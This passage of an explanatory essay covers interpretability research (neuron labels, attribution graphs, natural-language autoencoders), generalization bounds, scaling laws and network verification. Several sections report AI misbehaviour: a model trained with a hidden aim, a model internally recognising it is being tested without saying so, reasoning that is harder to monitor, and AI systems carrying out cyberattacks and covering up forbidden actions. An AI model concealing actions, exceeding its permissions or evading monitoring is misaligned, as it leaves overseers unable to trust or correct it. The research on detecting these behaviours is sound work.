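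So most of the weak activations contribute little on average, but the average doesn't show how their effect is spread across tokens. A rise of about 3% in average loss could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or a doubling of the loss on three tokens in every hundred and no change on the rest. If those three tokens determined a diagnosis, the weak activations would matter very much.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by role and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

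To test whether these labels predict behaviour, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Using only the description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The test was fairly easy, however, because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a random page, but distinguishing it from a passage about Utah would be harder.

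Their other tests were harder. They switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced its strong activations with values the judge had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Using the descriptions, the judge also wrote new text that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The descriptions therefore very likely capture something about what drives the neurons.

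### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier work described neurons by the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what neurons contribute to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responds to a prompt about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

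Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. If a neuron contributed one concept in medical text and an unrelated one in legal text, their test would not count it, because it never contributes both at once.

Shone and Dunlap examined two other reasons why researchers had given up on neurons. One was that representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. But when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other reason was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This held up, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented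 concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them.

A neuron's label is more convincing if someone can use it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them respond and what they contribute, and tried them as safety tools on open models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the neurons needed no labelled examples or further training.

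Neurons did better at steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The neurons' output directions worked about as well as directions that researchers had trained. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had retrained to have them.

Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is training intended to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped show how. Researchers who only asked the model questions could easily miss this, because the model stops giving the answers in either case.

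### From most neurons to under 0.01%

Cammarata's essay drew both excitement and doubt. *Media Monitor* relays several reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the work is not a full solution, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

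Cammarata and Hilton can both be right because their figures describe different things. Cammarata estimates the share of neurons whose job a person can name. Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole model, including how neurons combine to produce its behaviour. Even 1,000 neurons form almost 500,000 pairs, and in the XOR network the effect of one part could reverse depending on another. Someone could therefore name every neuron's job and still know very little about the combinations. But *Media Monitor* gives no method for Hilton's figure, so it's better to read it as an expert's view of the scale of the problem than as a measurement to compare with Cammarata's 90%.

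*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the test used by Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models. It counts how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other tested families that don't use a mixture of experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

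Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, a person reading one label a second would need more than three days to get through the neurons involved in a single token. That is far less than the 2,000 years the arithmetic would take for a model of similar size, but the reader would have a long list of topics and still not know how the neurons interact. Søgaard's argument that size makes networks opaque therefore still holds, even though single neurons have turned out to be fairly clear.

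The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons are included. The model Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

### How the choice of text affects the result

Researchers interpret a neuron by running text through the network, so the choice of text can change their conclusion. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this matters a great deal for the Goodfire studies. People want to look inside models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which ordinary documents represent poorly.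 The blogger proposes testing the labels on gibberish, on sequences with a made-up rule the model must work out from the prompt, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, on the instructions that companies give their models, and on prompts written to defeat safety training.

The post also suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt. If a user asks about Denver and a researcher reports that the Colorado neuron responded, this adds little to what the question already contained. The unlearning result easily meets this standard, since nothing in a prompt about cyberattacks would reveal that the model still has knowledge it appears to have lost.

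Even within ordinary text, sorting the tokens first can make neurons look selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons were unusually selective, but only when measuring each neuron on the tokens that the router sent to it. When they replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. They have not run this check on the model in the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

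Despite this objection, the labels could turn out to work just as well on gibberish as on Wikipedia. Until someone checks, they have the same limit as the dog-snout label described earlier, which was based on a sample of pictures.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time, which reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this warning about careless statistics to neural networks. It considers networks whose weights are still at their random starting values, so they have learned nothing. Several common methods still produce plausible explanations for them, including the feature attribution used to make heat-maps, sparse autoencoders, and probing, in which researchers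 train a small classifier to read some property from a network's activity. Even causal analyses, which measure the effect of changing something inside the network, can produce such explanations for untrained networks.

Suppose a neuron has random weights and a researcher runs 100,000 passages through it. French passages resemble one another as inputs, so if one produces a very high activation, others probably will too. A researcher who looks only at the top ten may see ten French passages and label the neuron "French". The label describes those passages correctly, but their similarity comes from the text and not from training.

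*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and compare it with definite alternatives. It also recommends that they check whether their data could single out one explanation. In a simple case, the two small networks gave the same answer and the same heat-map for the input (1,1), so those data could not single out one explanation.

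This criticism applies to some of the 2026 neuron studies more than others. A list of passages that activate a neuron is weak evidence, since researchers can find such passages for neurons in an untrained network too. Tigges and colleagues compare their neurons with random directions, which is the right kind of control. Results that depend on what a network has learned are harder to dismiss. For example, no method could uncover hidden knowledge of cyberattacks in a network with random weights, because it has none.

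### Tracing one whole answer

Even a person who knew what every neuron does could not say why a model gave a particular answer without also knowing which parts were active, what activated them and how they combined.

This is easy in the XOR network. For the input (1,1), h₁ contributes +2 to the output and h₂ contributes −2, so they cancel and the output is 0. A small diagram showing the active parts as dots and their contributions as arrows explains this answer. It would not explain the answer for (1,0), where h₂ is inactive and h₁ alone produces the output.

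*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents diagrams of this kind, called attribution graphs, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons. For each prompt, they ran the replacement and added "error nodes" to cover the difference between it and the original. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their size indicates how much is missing. The method also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, discarded the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

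One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", which it could do by finding Texas first or by having memorised a similar sentence. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both the two-step route and a shortcut.

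Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested it on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote saying a capital made it give an answer that was not a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A heat-map could have shown that the word "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

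In other graphs, the researchers found mechanisms they had not expected. When writing rhyming verse, the model sometimes planned a rhyme before starting the line, whereas they had thought it would improvise and find a rhyme at the end. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed the favoured word, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in the other. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have been planning, or the replacement model may have lacked the necessary features.

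Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so this figure is not a measured accuracy. Even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained person could often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one or two hours, but needed more time to check it. A company could do this for one disputed answer, but not for millions of answers a day.

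A graph may also mislead about which parts matter. The team studied a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden aim, which included recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features connected with the hidden aim influenced this answer only weakly, and less than features found in ordinary recipes. But when the researchers suppressed the hidden-aim features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

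Lindsey and colleagues see a very significant likelihood that their method would miss an important piece of computation, so a search for safety problems that finds none provides only weak reassurance. They write that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Lillicrap and Kording reached much the same conclusion in 2019 from examples involving cats, balloons and Go.

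Later work has tried to do without the replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, so researchers don't need more neurons than features to account for a behaviour. Their method therefore traces circuits through the neurons. This avoids the replacement model's errors, but researchers still have to work out what the neurons in the circuit mean.

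A different approach translates a model's internal state directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information in them.

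Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers backed up such findings with independent methods. These checks matter because the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, though the descriptions became more informative during training. Each description covers what a model's state contains at one point, whereas an attribution graph is meant to show how one state leads to the next. An auditor may therefore learn that a model had recognized a test without learning how that affected its answer.

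### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. It had made less progress towards a near-complete understanding than it had hoped, and in its own tests sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple trained classifiers at spotting harmful requests. The team also worried that without a practical task to test their findings on, researchers could mistake an appealing story for a real discovery. It now starts from specific safety problems and uses whatever method works, including simple ones like questioning the model.

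Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs.

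One reason Lindsey gives is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to monitor them. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident.

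Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now and do not imply that full understanding is out of reach. DeepMind's disappointment with its own progress is more direct evidence that full understanding is difficult. Investigators can often manage without it. For example, to find out why a model broke into a particular company's server, they may only need to identify the few features that drove that decision.

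## Why nobody can guarantee in advance that training will succeed

The methods in the previous section all start from an already trained network. Lipton's original version of algorithmic transparency instead requires a guarantee about training, before anyone runs it on a new dataset. Such a guarantee is possible for linear regression because of the shape of its error surface.

### The guarantee for linear regression

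Suppose a bank wants to predict how much of a loan each applicant will repay. Let X be a table of past borrowers, with one row per person and one column per variable, and let y be the list of amounts they repaid. A linear model predicts Xw, where w is the list of weights, and training looks for the w that minimises the sum of squared errors:

E(w) = ‖Xw − y‖²

This error surface is convex. If we join any two points on it with a straight line, the surface between them never rises above the line. A convex surface can't have separate valleys at different heights, so any place where it is flat is a lowest point. Setting the slope to zero gives the equation X′Xw = X′y, where X′ is the transpose of X (its columns are the rows of X). If no column of X is a combination of the others, the equation has exactly one solution:

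w = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the borrowers, so it holds for records that nobody has collected yet. Gradient descent with small enough steps will also reach these weights from any starting point.

If the table lists income in both pounds and pence, the columns are no longer independent, and infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. But they all make the same predictions, because the pence column is always 100 times the pounds column.

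### Two perfect networks with a bad average

The three-neuron XOR network gets all four of its inputs right, and it still does after its two hidden neurons swap places, so two different sets of weights have an error of 0. On a convex surface, every set of weights on the straight line between these two would have an error of 0 as well. Averaging each weight and threshold gives the halfway point:

h₁ = h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

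y = −0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂

For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), this network outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, when it should output 0, 1, 1 and 0. It gets three of the four wrong, with a mean squared error of about 1.7. The error surface has a hill between the two valleys, so it is not convex.

The hill itself does no harm, because the network is perfect in either valley. But the program can get stuck on a flat place high above the valleys, where there is no slope to follow. This can happen in a network without thresholds if its hidden neurons use tanh, a smooth function that is 0 at 0, and every weight starts at 0. The hidden neurons then all output 0, so changing an output weight has no effect. The output weights are also 0, so changing a hidden weight has no effect either. The slope is exactly zero, and the weights never move. Random starting values avoid this trap, but they don't rule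 out others.

### What theorists can prove about the descent

*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves that gradient descent, the standard downhill procedure, converges for feedforward networks of any width and depth, from any starting weights and on any dataset. This is an advance on what was known in 2016, but "converges" here means only that the program comes as close as we like to a place where the surface is flat. A network whose weights all start at zero meets that condition at the first step without having learned anything.

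The theorem also restricts how training runs. The neurons must use smooth functions, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, and each step size must follow a formula that depends on the current weights and error. For a four-layer network reading images of 3,072 numbers each, the formula gives step sizes below one six-billionth, whereas engineers often use about 0.001. The guaranteed speed also falls with depth. Halving the bound on the squared slope takes 4 times as many steps for a two-layer network and about a million times as many for a twenty-layer one, though Mu and Klabjan leave open whether this slowdown is a fundamental limit for ordinary networks.

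In their experiments, they kept the shape of the formula but tuned its overall scale, and training was faster and steadier than with a constant step size. But one two-layer network levelled off at a higher error than the deeper ones while its weights kept growing. They think the weights were heading toward a different flat region, infinitely far away.

Theorists can prove more about extremely wide networks. If the hidden layers are enormous compared with the number of training examples, and the starting weights are random, gradient descent can provably reach zero training error. Each weight then has to move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model, so something like the old guarantee applies again. Mu and Klabjan object that the weights of real networks move much further than this, and that networks whose weights stay near their starting values perform worse. They also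 discuss a 2026 theorem by Yuqing Wang that requires the network's width to exceed the number of examples multiplied by the number of inputs per example. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that means more than 47 million neurons.

*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) gives a single proof of fast convergence that covers many network designs. The result is exact only for infinitely small training steps, but its predictions also agreed well with experiments that used ordinary step sizes.

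### Networks that match on the test and differ elsewhere

Networks with different weights can behave the same way, as the swapped XOR network shows. Users care whether two training runs give the same answers. The answers may differ even when the two networks have the same test score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50, a common image-labelling network, 50 times on ImageNet. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the networks' accuracy was nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on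 the pixelated ones.

They also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on the labels for 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Part of the increase must come from the networks making more mistakes, since they were right on only 26% of ObjectNet and two networks that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels.

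In a more worrying medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right to about the same degree. Their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. The fifth type had only 287 images, but chance would rarely produce such a large increase in the spread of scores. A clinic that trained one network and tested it only on familiar cameras could not have known how well calibrated it would be on the fifth type.

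D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test together do not determine which of many equally good models training will return. It can happen in linear regression too. Suppose the customer's home town and the town of their branch match for every past borrower in the bank's table. Many sets of weights then fit equally well, but they give different predictions for the first customer who lives in a different town from their branch. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that underspecification arises because training and validation both measure error on data from the same source, which leaves performance on data from other sources undetermined.

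### A bound of 13.6 on an error rate

Even on data from the same source, a network that has learned its training examples perfectly may do badly on new ones. The simplest theorem about this concerns a training program that chooses from a finite set H of possible models. Take one model that someone fixes before seeing the data. Its error rate on m random examples will usually be close to its error rate on future examples, and the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). But training picks a model *after* seeing the data and may pick one that was merely lucky. To rule out luck for every model at once, we multiply that chance by the number of models, |H|. If we set the result equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

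gap between test and training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(22.2 million / 120,000), or about 13.6. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1, so even a network that got every future example wrong would satisfy it.

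The formula works well for small models. For a linear classifier with ten 32-bit weights and the same 60,000 examples, it gives a bound of 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, which anyone can calculate before training starts. If the classifier gets 8% of its training examples wrong, it will very probably get no more than 12.3% of new ones wrong. To bring the network's bound down to even 0.1, its developers would need about 1.1 billion examples, or a way to describe the trained network in about 1,700 bits, the space 54 weights normally take up.

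### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed why a cleverer proof of the same kind could not replace 13.6 with something useful. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled "truck". A network with about 1.65 million weights still learned to give the assigned label for 100% of the training images. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test.

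The two runs had the same network, number of examples and training settings. Yet the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points in one and 90 in the other. A bound that depends only on what the runs shared must allow for the gap of 90, so it can't explain the gap of 14. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure that theorists had used in such bounds, fails for the same reason. It measures how well a set of models can fit random labels, and for these networks it is close to its maximum.

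Zhang and colleagues also gave more than a million ImageNet images random labels from 1,000 categories, and a larger network could fit 95.2% of the labels. The usual precautions against overfitting could not explain the good results on true labels either, since using two of them raised the CIFAR-10 test score only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the experiment to separate optimisation from generalisation, since the optimiser works well even when there is nothing to learn. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical theory predicts that a simple set of models will fail visibly on meaningless data, because it can't fit the training examples. The ten-weight classifier would fail in this way. The large network's training error is zero on both meaningful and meaningless data, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

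### Bounds for networks that compress well

Researchers made progress by assigning each possible model h a probability P(h) before seeing the data, with higher probabilities for models that have shorter descriptions. The term ln|H|, which treats all models alike, then becomes ln(1/P(h)), roughly 0.69 times the compressed model's length in bits. A million-weight network counts as a 1,700-bit model if someone can compress it that far. A network that has memorised random labels will not compress nearly as well, because a random list has no shorter description than the list itself. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a distribution over networks near the trained one, and they are tighter when many of those networks perform as well as it does.

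*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first generalization bounds below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) improved the bounds for images by compressing networks much further. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended the bounds to language models that people use.

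| Year | Network and task | Guaranteed error at most | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Small networks, handwritten digits in two classes | 16–22% | 50% |
| 2022 | Handwritten digits in ten classes | 11.6% | 90% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% |
| 2022 | ImageNet | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| 2024 | LLaMA2-7B, next token | 47.5% | 99.99% |
| 2024 | LLaMA2-70B, next token | 58.3% | 99.99% |

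The 2017 bounds apply to a network that draws its weights at random for every prediction, and simply testing on held-out data gave a tighter bound of about 3%. The 2022 paper also reports bounds of 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet, but these use part of the training data to choose P. The paper notes that fitting a model on that part and testing it on the rest can give about as good a bound.

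*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) had to compress language models so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 method needs only 2 bits per weight and leaves the models fluent. But its guarantee is weaker for the 70-billion-weight model than for the 7-billion-weight one because the larger model's compressed file is so much bigger, even though the larger model predicts better. The guarantee also covers only passages from the dataset, and concerns how well the model would predict the next token if someone drew that token again. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) adds that a bound for a 2-bit copy may not hold for the original.

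Some newer guarantees are hardly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) guarantees that GPT-2 Small's loss is at most 14.84 bits per token. Guessing would give 15.62, and the measured loss is 7.37.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides what is probably the most useful bound so far. It applies to a late stage of training in which a language model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and learns from the answers that an automatic checker accepts. The researchers first trained a copy of Qwen3.5-4B normally, then trained a second copy to imitate it by adjusting only a very small set of numbers. Because the 4 billion original weights stay fixed, the bound depends only on the size of the adjustment. The guaranteed accuracy was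 within 6–11% of the second copy's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's by 9–51%. The guarantee holds only for problems from the same source as the training problems, which numbered at least 438,000 in each area. Nobody has shown that this method works on much larger models without losing accuracy.

### Certificates that come after training

All of these bounds depend on the finished network's training error and compressed size, which nobody knows before training. A company can use them to check whether a model will probably generalise before deploying it, but Lipton was asking for an assurance before training.

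Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call such measures "post-mortem" and doubt that they explain much. In one test, they trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and calculated its path norm, which depends on the sizes of the weights. Changing the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 could raise the path norm from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, while the test error barely changed. They also separated the 2022 compression bounds into their terms. The largest was the compressed network's training error, which was high, while the complexity term barely changed as the amount of data grew. The original network had almost no training error, so the bound may describe the compression better than it describes the network.

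Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that doesn't require a trained network. It depends on how likely random weights are to fit the training labels, and it correctly ranked three image collections by difficulty. It is the closest thing to a guarantee in advance, though it still requires the labelled data. But they calculate it by replacing the real network with an infinitely wide idealisation, and the bound applies to a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the network a developer would use.

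### Scaling laws as a substitute

Companies that plan expensive training runs rely on extrapolation instead of proof. They train a series of smaller language models, measure the loss of each one, and fit a curve such as this:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other values come from the smaller runs. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 0.37 for β, so ten times as much text shrinks the last term to 43% of its size. The paper also notes that the best achievable loss has followed a power law over many orders of magnitude of computing power, and that the model's design affects it only weakly.

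This regularity is an observation, and the next model could depart from it without contradicting any theorem. Finzi and colleagues explain part of it by proving bounds on the gap between training and test loss that tighten as models grow, provided the amount of text grows in proportion. In a typical case, the gap is at most about 1.8 units per token, compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss from guessing of about 11. They do not know why the training loss itself falls as it does.

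Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, but customers care about particular abilities. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The model will answer about 11% of such questions correctly. If training raises its accuracy on each digit to 95%, the model will answer about 60% correctly. A steady improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Some abilities even get worse as models grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on a task closely followed the expected trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

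Broad averages are easier to predict. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites work by Owen, who found that performance on two large collections of tasks follows an S-shaped curve that researchers can extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) states that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, if they learned from the same data. A developer can therefore learn from one model what others at the same loss will be able to do. This doesn't help with a loss that no model has reached. As of January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

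### What is left of Lipton's claim

Lipton's complaint that nobody understands the training methods is less true than it was in 2016. Theorists now know conditions under which gradient descent converges, and others under which it fits the training data perfectly. These conditions are still far from those of ordinary practice, but the gap has narrowed and may well narrow further.

A network's weights can never be a unique solution, because swapping hidden neurons always gives another, but this matters little. A proof that every training run leads to the same behaviour would be much more valuable, but the 50 ResNets are evidence that this is false for some networks.

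Lipton's other point, that nobody can promise success on a new problem, still stands. In one respect it applies to every learning method, since none can predict random labels better than chance. Any promise about new inputs has to assume something about the data. The small linear model has the advantage that its training error will be high when the assumption fails. A large network's training error can be low even then, so a hospital that trains one on its own archive to detect tumours has to test it on scans it kept out of training. Judging by the retinal cameras, these should include scans from any new machine the hospital plans to use.

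## What can be proved about a trained network on new inputs

The bounds in the previous section limit how often a network is wrong on average, but Vilone and Longo asked for a proof that a trained model works correctly on new observations. Researchers in formal verification try to provide such proofs for individual networks. They choose a set of inputs and write a specification, which here is a condition the output must meet for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the condition always holds, or for a counterexample, an input that breaks it. The set can contain infinitely many inputs, almost all of which the network has never been given.

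### Bounds for the three-neuron network

The XOR network from earlier computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, and it outputs 0 for the input (1,1). Suppose the inputs come from sensors that sometimes read a little low. We want a proof that y stays below 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Interval arithmetic passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one step at a time:

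x₁ + x₂ is in [1.8, 2]

h₁ is in [1.8, 2], and h₂ is in [0.8, 1]

y is in [1.8 − 2 × 1, 2 − 2 × 0.8] = [−0.2, 0.4]

Because 0.4 is below 0.5, these few lines are a complete proof for every point in the square.

If the sensors can read as low as 0.8, the same steps put y in [−0.4, 0.8], which proves nothing. Yet the true range is [0, 0.4], so there is no counterexample. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two neurons share their inputs, so the upper bound of 0.8 combines h₁ = 2, which requires both inputs to be 1, with h₂ = 0.6, which requires both to be 0.8. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer until the intervals are too wide to be useful.

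Cutting each side of the square into five pieces gives 25 smaller squares. The worst upper bound among them is 0.48, and the proof succeeds. But the same cuts for a small colour photograph, which has 3,072 input numbers, would produce 5 to the power of 3,072 boxes.

Carrying formulas through the network works better than carrying numbers. Both hidden neurons are on everywhere in the square, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives the exact range. Linear bound propagation, the method behind the best current verifiers, extends this to neurons that may be on or off. It encloses the bent ReLU function between straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose.

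### Splitting neurons into on and off

Exact methods remove the looseness by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Let both inputs range over everything from 0 to 1, and ask for a proof that y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The neuron h₁ needs no split, because the sum of the inputs is never negative, but h₂ does:

- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is off and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1.
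- If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, h₂ is on and y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1.

Within each case the network is linear, so a computer can settle it efficiently with linear programming. But a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. For 300 neurons, that is at most about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Verifiers use branch and bound to avoid most of them. They first compute cheap bounds for the whole set. If these don't settle the question, they pick one neuron whose state is uncertain, split on it, and compute new bounds for each half. They drop any half where the bounds suffice and keep splitting the rest. Given unlimited time, this method always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

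Many of the 2ⁿ on/off combinations can't occur. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. A hundred lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations can occur within them. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this geometry to show that the time needed to verify a shallow network is polynomial in the number of neurons, provided everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. The number of regions rises steeply with the number of inputs, so the result is little help with photographs, which have many inputs.

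### NP-completeness

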